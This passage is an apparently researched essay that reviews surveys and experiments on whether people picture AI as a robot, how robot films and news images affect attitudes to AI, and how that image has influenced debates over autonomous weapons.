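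When the children chose from the pictures, 199 of them picked the robot, 172 the chatbot and 168 a robot vacuum cleaner. About three-quarters therefore recognised a chatbot as AI, including many who must have drawn something else. Software is hard to draw, so the drawings probably exaggerate how often children think of robots. Newspapers print pictures of robots for the same reason. Twenty-eight children (12%) picked only devices such as the robot, the vacuum cleaner and an old-fashioned telephone. They come closest to believing that AI must be a physical object, though the telephone suggests that some were guessing.

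The figures from these studies depend heavily on what people had to do:

| Who answered | What they had to do | Share who chose robots |
|---|---|---|
| British adults (Cave and colleagues) | Describe AI to a friend | 25% |
| American adults (Cheng and colleagues) | Compare AI to something | 8% |
| American adults (Pew Research Center) | Name the first technology that comes to mind | About 10%, including science fiction |
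| Cypriot children (Kasinidou and colleagues) | Define AI | 21% |
| The same children | Draw AI | 33% |
| The same children | Pick AI from eight pictures | 85% |

We can't conclude that the robot association fell from 25% before ChatGPT to 10% in 2026, because the two surveys set different tasks. The British could mention several things in their descriptions, while the Americans named the first technology they thought of, so someone who thought of a chatbot first and a robot second would be counted only under chatbots. Among the Cypriot children, a change of task was enough to move the figure from 21% to 85%. Pew Research Center had also never asked its question before, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. We can be more confident that more American adults now think first of chatbots than of robots.

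### What people are afraid of

People's fears about AI are better evidence than their mental pictures of it, because many of the harms they worry about don't involve a body. In the eight-country survey, 52% of people expected to have less privacy because of AI. One American suspected that a phone was listening to conversations to choose adverts. Someone who thinks software is spying on them, and objects to it, doesn't believe AI needs a robot body to cause harm.

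Fear of job losses is a less clear example. In the same survey, 53% expected AI to destroy jobs, but Kelley and colleagues noticed that people connected robots in particular with unemployment. A translator who fears being replaced is presumably thinking of software, but a warehouse worker may well be thinking of a robot.

Cave and colleagues asked about a threat closer to the plot of *The Terminator*. They gave people eight statements about the future. The one about an uprising was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, with no mention of robots. On a scale from 1 to 10, 30% of people rated it as likely (8 or more) and 16% as unlikely (3 or less), and 45% were concerned about it. Slightly more, 51%, were concerned about relying too much on machines, and just as many were concerned about coming to prefer AI's company to other people's.

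So a good number of British people took a threat from computers seriously. The researchers had just told them that AI meant computer systems that do tasks normally needing human intelligence, which may have steered their thoughts away from robots. The statement also leaves open how computers would use their power, so some people who thought it likely may have imagined a computer commanding a robot army, as in the films.

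A British government survey from 2023 found similar fears. According to UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI*, 45% of people feared that AI would take jobs, 35% that people would lose creativity and problem-solving skills, and 34% that humans would lose control of it. When the researchers asked for a single word about AI, "scary" was among the most common answers, but we can't tell from one word what those people found scary.

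*Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a German study in which 1,110 members of the public and 119 AI researchers rated scenarios from a list of 71. The public feared AI that would replace human relationships, control information or escape human control, while the experts thought these outcomes unlikely. Both groups saw serious danger in criminals using AI. A program can control information or help a fraudster without a body, so the public's fears were not limited to robots. The report is from July 2026, but most of the answers are from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out and long before AI agents broke into computers.

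When the polling company YouGov interviewed Americans about AI at more length, 63% mentioned its usefulness in everyday activities, more than mentioned any other subject. People who use AI to write emails may still fear it, but they would find it hard to believe that it exists only in robots.

### Fear of a human body

Two surveys suggest that a body makes AI more frightening. SWPS University, in Poland, published the results of face-to-face interviews with 1,008 Poles in May 2023. The most common worry was that AI could take human form (48%), followed by the worries that it could become independent of people (47%) and form close relationships with them (45%). In a sample of this size, chance could easily move each figure by three percentage points, so it isn't clear which worry was really the most common.

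These Poles may have been afraid of something other than being killed by an android. An AI in human form could also deceive people, replace them or seduce them, and the high figure for close relationships suggests that some respondents had such things in mind. The survey was part of a project on AI in science fiction, so the people who wrote the questions may have been thinking of films too. Respondents could report both a fear of human-looking AI and a fear of AI that escapes control. Nearly half reported each fear, and many probably had both.

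The other survey is older, but it asked about particular uses of AI. The Royal Society commissioned Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), which asked the British public about programs that learn from data. According to a World Economic Forum summary (2017), people worried most that a robot acting on what such a program had learned would physically hurt them. They saw self-driving cars and machines in the home as very risky. In general, they saw more risk in uses of AI that had a body, because these could physically harm people.

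This supports the critics, since it shows that people connect danger with bodies and don't just picture a robot. But it was also a sensible answer for 2017, because a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian and a program that recommends films mostly can't. The people in the survey were ranking dangers, so they could put a car above a piece of software without thinking the software was harmless. The World Economic Forum did worry that they were overlooking something, and gave the example of programs that predict where crimes will happen. These can do damage on a large scale because they affect so many people and their workings are secret.

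Cave and colleagues had a similar worry about the 156 respondents, a quarter of the total, who mentioned robots. They suggested that imagining AI with a body might encourage people to worry about killer robots and neglect biased algorithms. Their survey doesn't test this, though they could have checked whether those respondents were less concerned than the others about harms that software can cause.

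### When one answer covers both AI and robots

In 2023 YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three. About 17% chose "AI/robots". This option covers people who fear a superintelligence with no body, people who fear the Terminator, and people who think AI is harmless until it gets a robot body, so the result doesn't show how many hold each view.

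The mention of robots might also have changed how many people chose the option. Some probably chose it because robots are easy to imagine, and others may have avoided it because robots made the danger sound silly. The 17% figure doesn't show which effect was larger.

Like YouGov, other pollsters have asked about AI and robots together. Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that an overwhelming majority of Americans think "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked 1,099 Americans whether "robots/AIs" might harm them personally, other people in the United States or future generations. They also asked whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, without mentioning robots. Separate questions covered trust in chatbots and trust in robots. A researcher could use the answers to see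 which people trust less, but not which they think is more dangerous, because plenty of people distrust chatbots for getting facts wrong.

Taking the word "robots" out of the question may not help much. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans about AI, robots, or AI and robots. The answers were much the same for all three wordings, which suggests that people treated the terms as largely overlapping. If many people think of robots whenever a pollster says "AI", a question that mentions only AI has the same problem as YouGov's, but the problem isn't visible in the wording.

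The experiment is from well before ChatGPT. Dreksler and colleagues expected the link with robots to change as people used chatbots or bought robots for their homes. Both are now happening, so somebody should repeat the experiment.

### Naming the end of the world

A survey can also avoid suggesting robots by not giving people a list of answers. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The researchers used a language model to help sort the answers, checked the model's sorting by hand, and weighted the results to match the population.

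Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, had asked a similar open question in two other countries, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI.

These results suggest that films have not left the public terrified of a robot uprising. Most adults have presumably heard of the Terminator, yet about nine in ten British people mention neither AI nor robots when they list three ways humanity could end.

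The results don't show what the other 9% had in mind, however, because Rethink Priorities counted an answer as AI if it mentioned AI, artificial intelligence or robots. The question avoided suggesting robots to people, but the coding grouped answers about robots with answers about AI. This would be easy to fix, because the original answers exist and someone could count how many contain the word "robot".

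In YouGov's survey, 17% chose "AI/robots" from a list, while 9% named AI unprompted in the later survey. Nearly everyone in the later survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average, which should have made AI a more common answer in the later survey. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may never have thought of the danger until they saw it on a list, and that others may have thought of it but didn't mention it for fear of looking foolish.

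Someone who privately thinks that AI will kill us with an army of androids might also be too embarrassed to say so in a survey. Open questions may therefore underestimate both the fear of AI and the role of robots in it.

### Two people out of 342

In 2023 the same organisation had come closer than anyone else to testing whether people think dangerous AI must be a robot, by asking why they dismissed the danger. It showed about 1,100 American adults a statement, signed by many AI scientists, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The 342 people who disagreed (31.2%) explained why, and the researchers recorded their reasons, sometimes more than one per person.

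| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI is not physical | 0.6% |

The last row represents just two people. If the lack of a body were a leading reason for dismissing the danger, far more should have mentioned it. Chance is unlikely to explain such a low number. If 2% of all such people would give this reason, a sample of 342 would contain about seven of them on average, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be only about 3%.

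People gave other reasons from the Future of Life Institute's list of myths more often than the one about robots. About 17 wrote that AI could not cause extinction, typically because it has no consciousness or emotions, so the mistake about consciousness was roughly eight times as common in these answers as the mistake about robots. About 30 wrote that people would stay in control, many because they thought a program could do only what its makers told it to do. Only about ten called the fear science fiction, which should reassure those who worry that the Terminator has kept people from taking the subject seriously.

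### Why people may not mention it

Many people may believe a reason that few of them give. If you asked people why they weren't afraid of being eaten by a shark in their kitchen, few would explain that sharks need water. They would say that the idea was ridiculous, or that they had other things to worry about. Similarly, many of the people who wrote that AI would not cause extinction didn't explain why, and some of them may have taken it for granted that a computer can't hurt anyone.

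The belief may also be hidden inside other answers. Someone who writes that people will always be in control may be imagining a box on a desk that anyone could unplug. The researchers recorded only what people wrote, so they would count this answer under control rather than lack of a body. That is the right way to code answers, but it means that 0.6% is the share who mentioned the reason, not the share who believed it.

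The statement itself encouraged a different answer, because it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and people naturally replied that those were worse. Having answered the question, few would have gone on to list all their other objections. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. They may reject an idea because it feels absurd and only then look for an argument.

A larger gap in this evidence is that the researchers analysed only the people who disagreed with the statement. Someone who believes that AI can kill only with robots, but expects companies to build millions of them, has good reason to agree that extinction is a serious risk. People who learned about AI entirely from *The Terminator* might well think this way. Nobody has counted how many of those who agreed were thinking of armed robots.

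### A narrower belief

The belief that AI can be dangerous only as a robot is probably uncommon in its full form. Many people fear that AI will spy on them, spread false information or help criminals, and software can do all of this. Americans now think of chatbots more readily than robots, so it would be surprising if many of them believed that AI without a body was completely safe.

A narrower belief could be much more common. People may accept that software can steal their money or their job, but think it would need robots to kill large numbers of people or take over a country. Every survey described so far is compatible with this. It would explain why the British public in 2017 associated physical danger with machines that have bodies, and why people can worry about loss of control without explaining how a computer would take it.

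A pollster could measure this belief by randomly splitting a sample in half. One half would rate how likely it is that an AI that runs on ordinary computers and controls no robots could cause many deaths. The other half would rate the same risk for an AI that controls robots. With about 1,600 people in each half, the poll would usually detect a difference of five percentage points. Asking a follow-up question about how the deaths might happen would show whether people in the first half had imagined robots anyway.

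A question testing this belief should ask whether software alone could force a hospital to turn emergency patients away. The correct answer is yes, because the WannaCry ransomware did this to five English hospital trusts in 2017. This would be fairer than asking about extinction, because an AI that had wiped out humanity would probably need machines to keep itself going, so a person who insisted on robots might have a point.

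## Do films change what people believe about AI?

People who think AI would need robots to kill on a large scale may not have learned this from a film. To show that films are responsible, researchers have to compare people who have watched different things but are otherwise alike. The best way is to run an experiment that randomly selects who sees a film, a picture or a phrase. A cheaper way is to ask people what they have watched and check whether it is correlated with their opinions. But people who chose to watch more robot films may have been different from the start.

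### Three ways a film could do it

The slowest process is cultivation, in which people who see the same kinds of character for years come to expect them in real life. George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed the theory in 1976, when they argued that television was probably becoming the main source of ideas shared by huge numbers of strangers. In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) explains how this could work for robots. Someone who keeps seeing silver, human-shaped robots on screen comes to think of robots that way. If those robots are often violent, violence becomes part of the idea too, and the person may then assume that a real silver robot is violent even though it has done nothing.

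If cultivation produced the robot requirement, people who have watched the most robot films should be the most likely to hold it. But watching many of them would more naturally teach people that robots are dangerous than that software is safe. Someone who watches a crime drama every night may overestimate how many people get shot without concluding that poison is harmless. Cultivation could even have the opposite effect. Banks imagines a person who knows AI mostly from characters such as Cortana, a digital assistant in the video game *Halo*, and who might not recognise a physical robot as AI.

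Ideas that often occur together become linked in memory, so bringing one to mind makes the others easier to recall within moments, an effect called priming. A picture of a Terminator above an article may make a reader think of guns and metal skulls, and if a pollster then asks about the dangers of AI, the reader may mention robots. The association with robots should therefore be stronger just after someone sees the picture and then fade. Priming does not give readers a new reason to think software is harmless, but those who see such pictures every week may seldom think about software.

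Films could also change beliefs through absorption, which researchers call narrative transportation. In The Conversation's *Could The Hunger Games turn your teen into a revolutionary*, a researcher who studies the effects of stories describes losing oneself in a story as a major cause of changes in attitude. People caught up in a plot argue with it less. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, mentions several experiments in which people read stories containing correct and incorrect information, then used both in a quiz about the real world. Readers relied on the information less when the story had a fantastical setting, possibly because they kept fantasy and fact apart.

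The beliefs that absorption should produce depend on the story. A viewer absorbed in *Terminator 3* should come to believe that software on millions of ordinary computers can start a nuclear war, which contradicts the idea that dangerous AI must be a robot. A viewer absorbed in a film where the hero saves the world by crushing a robot might conclude that an AI is harmless once its body is gone.

### Calling a weapon a killer robot

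The simplest experiments change only a few words. Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants autonomous weapons banned, accused it of using scare tactics. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the accusation in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. One question, about letting machines choose targets, used dry military language about weapons for half the sample and the phrase "lethal robots" for the other half. Another asked half about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and the other half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

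The wording made almost no difference, and the small differences were within the survey's margin of error. Nearly 40% of people strongly opposed the weapons. With 500 people in each half, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily have gone undetected, but an effect that small would still make the wording a weak scare tactic.

A reader commented under the post, worried instead that such a comic-book name would stop people from taking the weapons seriously. Carpenter replied that the survey had tested both ideas and found little effect either way. But some people may have found the name frightening while others found it silly, which would have left the average almost unchanged.

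Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller test in 2018, which they describe on Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half got it afterwards. Calling the weapons "killer robots" again made no significant difference, and neither did seeing the list first.

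Heavy viewers of science fiction were the exception. They opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and more still if they had just gone through the list. The gap between fans and everyone else is only a correlation. But who got the list first was random, so the extra opposition among fans who did is better evidence that thinking about films affected their answers. This fits priming well, because a film title can only bring back what a person already remembers. But the result comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who test several subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance.

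Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained in their own words why they feared autonomous weapons. They were more likely to give moral or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans mostly dislike these weapons because of what the weapons would do.

These experiments could not have detected the belief that dangerous AI must be a robot. The questions were about weapons with physical bodies, so someone who thinks only robots are dangerous could give the same answers as someone who also fears software.

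### Putting a robot next to the text

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran a test closer to the complaint about news pictures. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI as computers and machines that make decisions and think in ways similar to humans. Some people also read that AI could make people safer and improve their lives, some that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, some read both statements, and some read neither.

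Chance also decided which pictures they saw:

- no picture
- an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri
- two real personal robots with a roughly human shape
- a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film

People then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

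The text had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read only the frightening one. The pictures had no clear effect on their own and accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in support, but they made some difference when combined with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the Echo Dot and the Siri logo with the hopeful statement, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one.

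Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not know what a picture implies about AI until they read the text, which would explain why a picture of the Terminator had little effect by itself. In *A Clearer Picture*, by contrast, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues found that pictures from news reports on war and conflict, shown alone, changed opinions more than text did. Unlike a picture of the Terminator, which everyone knows is fictional, a war photograph is evidence of a real event.

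The experiment can't show whether the film villains made people think that AI needs a body to be dangerous, because the researchers didn't ask how people thought AI might cause harm. A person might support AI less after seeing the villains because they fear robots, software, or both. The pictures also mixed the two, since Skynet is a network and the Terminator and Ultron are robots. An editor who puts a picture of a robot above an alarming article may still make readers slightly more hostile to AI.

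Obozintsev used longer texts in a 2018 experiment with 176 students in the United States. Each student read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises people's emotions. One version described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described risks, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seemed depressed. A third described both, and the last had only a neutral introduction.

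The versions made no significant difference to how worried the students were, how safe they thought AI was, or whether they thought it would do more harm than good. The only significant result was that how hopeful and enthusiastic the students felt depended on the combination of benefits and risks. Obozintsev ran three tests on each of about a dozen measures, so one or two significant results would be likely by chance.

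The students had just read about software with no body, but when the survey asked what came to mind when they heard or read about AI, they often mentioned robots, with answers such as "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". The answers showed no clear pattern by version, so the articles probably didn't prompt the mentions of robots. Students evidently still associated AI with robots after a few minutes of reading about something else.

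### After a whole film

A sentence or a picture is a poor substitute for a film like *The Terminator*, which tells a story over nearly two hours. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, three journalists go to interview the inventor of a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

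Those who had watched the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of robots that care for old people than those who had not. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was still 0.97 about two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, both small enough to be due to chance. The sample was too small to show whether the film changed their willingness, since the true effect just after it could have been anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

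Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots suited their own values, and the students who felt this were more willing to use one. But the study randomized only which film each student saw, so the later steps in this effect are correlations.

The more relevant result here is that one film seems to have given people a more definite concept of a particular kind of machine, and that the effect lasted for at least two weeks. A film about a killing machine might do the same, and a person with a very definite idea of AI as a killing machine might find it harder to imagine any other kind of AI. This is speculation. Appel and colleagues measured only how clear the students thought their ideas were, and a clear idea can still be wrong.

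*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) found that fiction can also change what people think is right. The study included three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 college-age people, according to an account on Good Authority. Each experiment randomly assigned people to one of three groups, at least one of which got a dystopian story. People who got one were consistently more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence.

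The Critical Flame's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism* describes a last experiment, which compared fiction with reality. One group got a story from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel government. Another watched news footage of police using tear gas and water cannon against protesters, and a third saw nothing. The news footage had little effect, but the fiction group was about seven or eight percentage points more likely than the news group to accept radical and violent acts as legitimate.

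None of the experiments was about robots. Alliance for Peacebuilding's *How does fiction shape politics* quotes the researchers' definition of the genre, which involves a world dominated by an overwhelmingly powerful government "or other controlling entity". Colossus, the film computer that rules the world with nuclear missiles, might just qualify. Still, the experiments make it hard to dismiss the charge against robot films on the grounds that everyone knows they are fiction, since everyone knows that *The Hunger Games* is fiction too.

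Jones and Paris also found no evidence for the common view that dystopian stories make people trust politics less. People can easily misjudge what audiences will take from a film, and critics who assume that films about killer robots teach people to fear robots may have done so.

### People who watch robot films like robots

Surveys have repeatedly found that people who know more robot films feel better about robots. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 films they had seen and how they felt about robots. The films included friendly robots, such as WALL·E, and threatening ones, such as the Terminator. The more of these films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes were. The correlation was -0.281, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect negative one, so the number of films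 seen was associated with about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

When the researchers looked at each film separately, people who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL·E* had slightly more positive attitudes. All three films have sympathetic robots. Having seen *The Terminator* made no significant difference.

*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) found something similar among 379 older adults with an average age of 66. Those who could recall more robots from the media were less anxious about robots. Participants could list up to three robot films, and 160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three, according to *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* (Green). The comparison was narrow because everyone named at least one film, so the study compared people who remembered one with people who remembered two or three. Recalling even threatening robots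 such as the Terminator seemed to go with lower anxiety, although the link was strongest for sympathetic, human-like robots.

The survey can't show that remembering robots from films eases older people's anxiety, although Penn State, where the researchers worked, announced that it may help. People who already like robots may choose to watch more films about them, so those who have seen the most robot films could like robots more even if no film ever changed their minds. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that science-fiction fans may be interested in technology to begin with. They also collected nearly half of their answers at a screening of *Blade Runner* where visitors could meet a real robot, and people who buy tickets for such an evening aren't typical.

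Memory could explain part of the result among older people. An 80-year-old who can name three films when asked may have a better memory than someone who can name only one, and may find new gadgets less daunting for the same reason.

These surveys are still evidence against the idea that robot films leave their audiences terrified of robots. If films had a strong effect of this kind, an even stronger tendency for robot lovers to watch such films would have to be masking it. The surveys are much weaker evidence on whether films make people believe that dangerous AI must be a robot, because a person can love WALL·E and still assume that an AI would need a body to hurt anyone.

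Banks looked at what people think robots are, which is closer to the question. In a survey, 410 Americans explained in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named robot characters they remembered, and the Terminator was one of the most common. A program picked out 25 words that appeared often in the explanations. The most central were about tasks, programming, humans and machines, and the list also included "vacuum", "metal" and "assembly". It had no word for killing or violence, which cultivation by the *Terminator* films should have added. But the questions didn't mention danger, so people may have had no reason to bring it up.

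Banks found no link between the number of characters people remembered and the ideas in their explanations of robots. The statistics imply that this test included only about 49 people, so it could have missed a weak or moderate relationship. Banks also found no link between those explanations and how good people thought the characters were or how much sympathy they felt for them. These ratings were somewhat related to how people judged a real robot they saw in a video. Films may therefore affect how people feel about a robot more than what they think a robot is.

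### Do science-fiction viewers overlook software?

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) partly tests whether films cause people to associate AI with robots. In its panel survey, the same 1,936 Americans who took part in the picture experiment said what came to mind first when they thought of AI. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention a fictional AI. But they were no more likely to give a general answer about technology, the category that included mentions of robots, or to say that AI could get out of control.

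This is some evidence against the view that films make people think of robots, but it is not decisive, because robots made up only about 60% of the answers in that category. If science-fiction viewers said "robots" more often and "computers" less often, the category's total could have stayed the same. The researchers recorded robots separately, so someone could check this with their data.

About six months later, Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again. This let them check whether science-fiction viewing predicted a later change in support for AI, which is better evidence than a single survey. Viewing predicted a change only in combination with other habits, such as following technology news. Among people who regularly followed that news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch science fiction, on the same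 scale from 0 to 4. Among people who didn't follow it, the figures were 2.40 and 2.33.

Conversation had the opposite effect. Science-fiction fans who often talked about technology had a predicted score of 1.77, against 2.65 for fans who never did. The researchers suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable at the time, made fans take the friendly AIs more seriously, while frightening films gave people more to talk about. Both explanations are plausible, but the combinations of habits added less than one percentage point to the variation the model explained.

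*Artists or art thieves* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,035 Americans about image generators, a kind of AI with no body. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art and more likely to believe that image generators would take jobs. At least in this survey, watching more science fiction was not associated with overlooking a harm that software can do.

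For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 where they got their information about AI and what they thought AI could do. People who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. But they were 1.39 times as likely to believe that it could run surveillance on people, which doesn't require a robot. People who got information from the news were 1.57 times as likely to believe this.

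Those ratios call for some caution because people could tick as many answers as they liked. Someone who ticks many boxes will tend to tick both "entertainment" and "surveillance", whether or not films have influenced them. Even so, if the critics were right, people who learn about AI from films would be less aware of surveillance than other people, and the survey did not find this.

Another comparison in the same survey gives the critics more support. The researchers asked whether entertainment media represent AI realistically. The table includes only people who agreed or disagreed, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

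| Believed that AI could | Thought entertainment was realistic (455 people) | Thought it was unrealistic (175 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| Run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Take over the world | 24% | 19% |

People who trusted films were less likely to think AI could spy on people or take their jobs, but slightly more likely to think it could take over the world. Nader and colleagues report this last difference, of five points, as statistically significant, but with groups of this size it could easily be due to chance. The 14-point difference on surveillance is much harder to explain by chance.

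Of all these surveys, this finding comes about as close as any to what the critics describe, a public that takes films seriously and overlooks the harms of ordinary software. But films may not be the cause. People who know a lot about AI are likely both to know about facial recognition and to find films unrealistic. Those who thought films were realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI, which would be surprising if *The Terminator* had shaped their views.

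Nader and colleagues asked whether people thought of AI as having a body. Only 16% said that it did, 19% said that it didn't, and 51% said it depended on the context. Most people, then, did not think of AI as always having a body, but the answers don't show whether people thought AI needed one to be dangerous. Comparing the answers with the films each person had seen would directly test whether films are linked to thinking of AI as having a body.

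### Experiments since ChatGPT

Almost all of this evidence predates ChatGPT. Stories probably influence people's beliefs most when they know a subject only from stories. In 2013 a great many people knew AI only that way, but someone who now uses a chatbot every day has better evidence about it than any film can supply. Films may therefore have lost some of their influence on what people think AI is. They may have kept more of their influence on beliefs about an AI takeover, since nobody has lived through one.

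*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments from August 2025 that varied how human a bodiless AI seemed. In one, 862 Germans read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions. Each person read a randomly assigned version that emphasised either progress or risk and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. People trusted AI more when the article emphasised progress. Describing the chatbot as precise and objective also increased their trust.

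In the other experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and jobs, again emphasising either progress or risk, and then talked to a chatbot themselves. The chatbot was either "Kai", which had a picture of a person and a friendly manner, or "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a dry manner. Kai gave people a stronger sense that somebody was there, and this sense was associated with more positive opinions of the chatbot. The article about progress indirectly improved those opinions by making people less afraid. All these effects were modest.

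A human face therefore did not simply make AI more frightening, contrary to the simplest complaint about humanoid pictures. But Kai was helpful and had only a face. The experiments measured whether people trusted a chatbot as a source of scientific information, and didn't compare a dangerous program with a dangerous robot.

Explanations might change beliefs more than pictures do. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) tested different definitions of AI by questioning people before and after they were given one. The two best definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. Overall, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The study addressed the mistaken belief that AI is conscious, but researchers could test the belief that dangerous AI must be a robot in the same way,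 by explaining how software can do harm and then asking whether AI needs a body to be dangerous.

### The question they didn't ask

None of these studies tests whether people believe that dangerous AI must be a robot. The researchers mostly measured whether people liked robots, supported AI or opposed a weapon. If someone's support for AI has fallen from 2.7 to 2.2, we can't tell from those scores whether that person is afraid of a robot or a program in a power station.

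The experiments also can't rule out a slow effect. Cultivation is supposed to take years, and people in these experiments saw at most one film. Surveys can cover a lifetime of viewing, but they have trouble separating the effects of films from the tastes of the people who choose them. Even a perfect comparison of heavy and light viewers would miss an influence that changed everyone's beliefs by the same amount. Someone who has never seen *The Terminator* has probably seen its red-eyed skull on a magazine, heard the jokes, and grown up among people who have watched it.

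A good experiment on news pictures would give all readers the same report about an AI agent breaking into a company's computers. Researchers would randomly assign them to see a humanoid robot above it, a row of servers or no picture. Readers would then estimate how likely it was that an AI with no access to robots could cause many deaths, and describe how it might happen. If those who saw the robot gave lower estimates than the others, critics would have their first direct evidence that such pictures make people underestimate the danger from software. If they only mentioned robots more often, the picture would have strengthened only the association with robots. The researchers should ask again a few weeks later, because an effect that had disappeared by then would be priming rather than a lasting change in belief.

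Testing films would take longer. Researchers could show some people *The Terminator*, others *Colossus* and others a film without AI, then ask the same questions. If viewers of *The Terminator* were less worried about software than viewers of *Colossus*, that might just be because *Colossus* had made its viewers more worried. To conclude that *The Terminator* had reduced worry, researchers would have to find that its viewers were also less worried about software than people who saw the film without AI.

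## Does the robot picture affect policy?

A belief that few people hold can still matter if those few write laws or run armies. The picture of AI as a robot could affect policy in three ways:

- Officials might dismiss the danger of AI as science fiction.
- They might regulate robots and neglect software.
- Campaigners might use the picture to win attention for their cause.

The robot picture could both help people who want AI regulated, by drawing attention, and hinder them, by encouraging ridicule and neglect. A politician's joke about the Terminator isn't enough to show any of these effects. That would take evidence that someone decided differently because of the picture, and decision-makers don't always give their real reasons.

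### The charities that said no

The clearest case of science fiction hindering policy efforts involves weapons with bodies. Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), which Charli Carpenter wrote after attending a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, describes the slow start of the campaign against them. Scientists began warning about these weapons in 2007, and journalists were already referring to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in their coverage. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers, asked disarmament charities for help, the charities refused because of the hype. They worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. They did not launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until 2013.

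Their worry was reasonable. At the UN meeting in May 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin said the campaigners' position was based on "pathos" and "hype". Another expert, Nils Melzer, began with a slide from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of demonising the weapons. The people who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons; according to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the debate.

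This case is good evidence that a film's reputation can delay action, because organisations refused to take up a cause and gave the hype as their reason. That reputation can't account for the whole six-year delay, since fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and charities have other things to spend their money on. The case also fits badly with the idea that films make people take only robots seriously. If that were so, an armed robot should have been an easy subject for a campaign.

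### The Terminator in Washington

More recently, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, also dismissed the film. He said on a podcast in late 2025 that the biggest danger from AI was the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, not the one in *The Terminator*. He worried that people in power would use AI to control what everyone else reads and hears.

Sacks therefore dismissed the idea of a machine uprising but still saw danger in AI without a body, such as software that distorts the news. His remark also doesn't show that the film affected any decision. He opposed strict regulation for other reasons, including competition with China, and might have held the same view without James Cameron's films.

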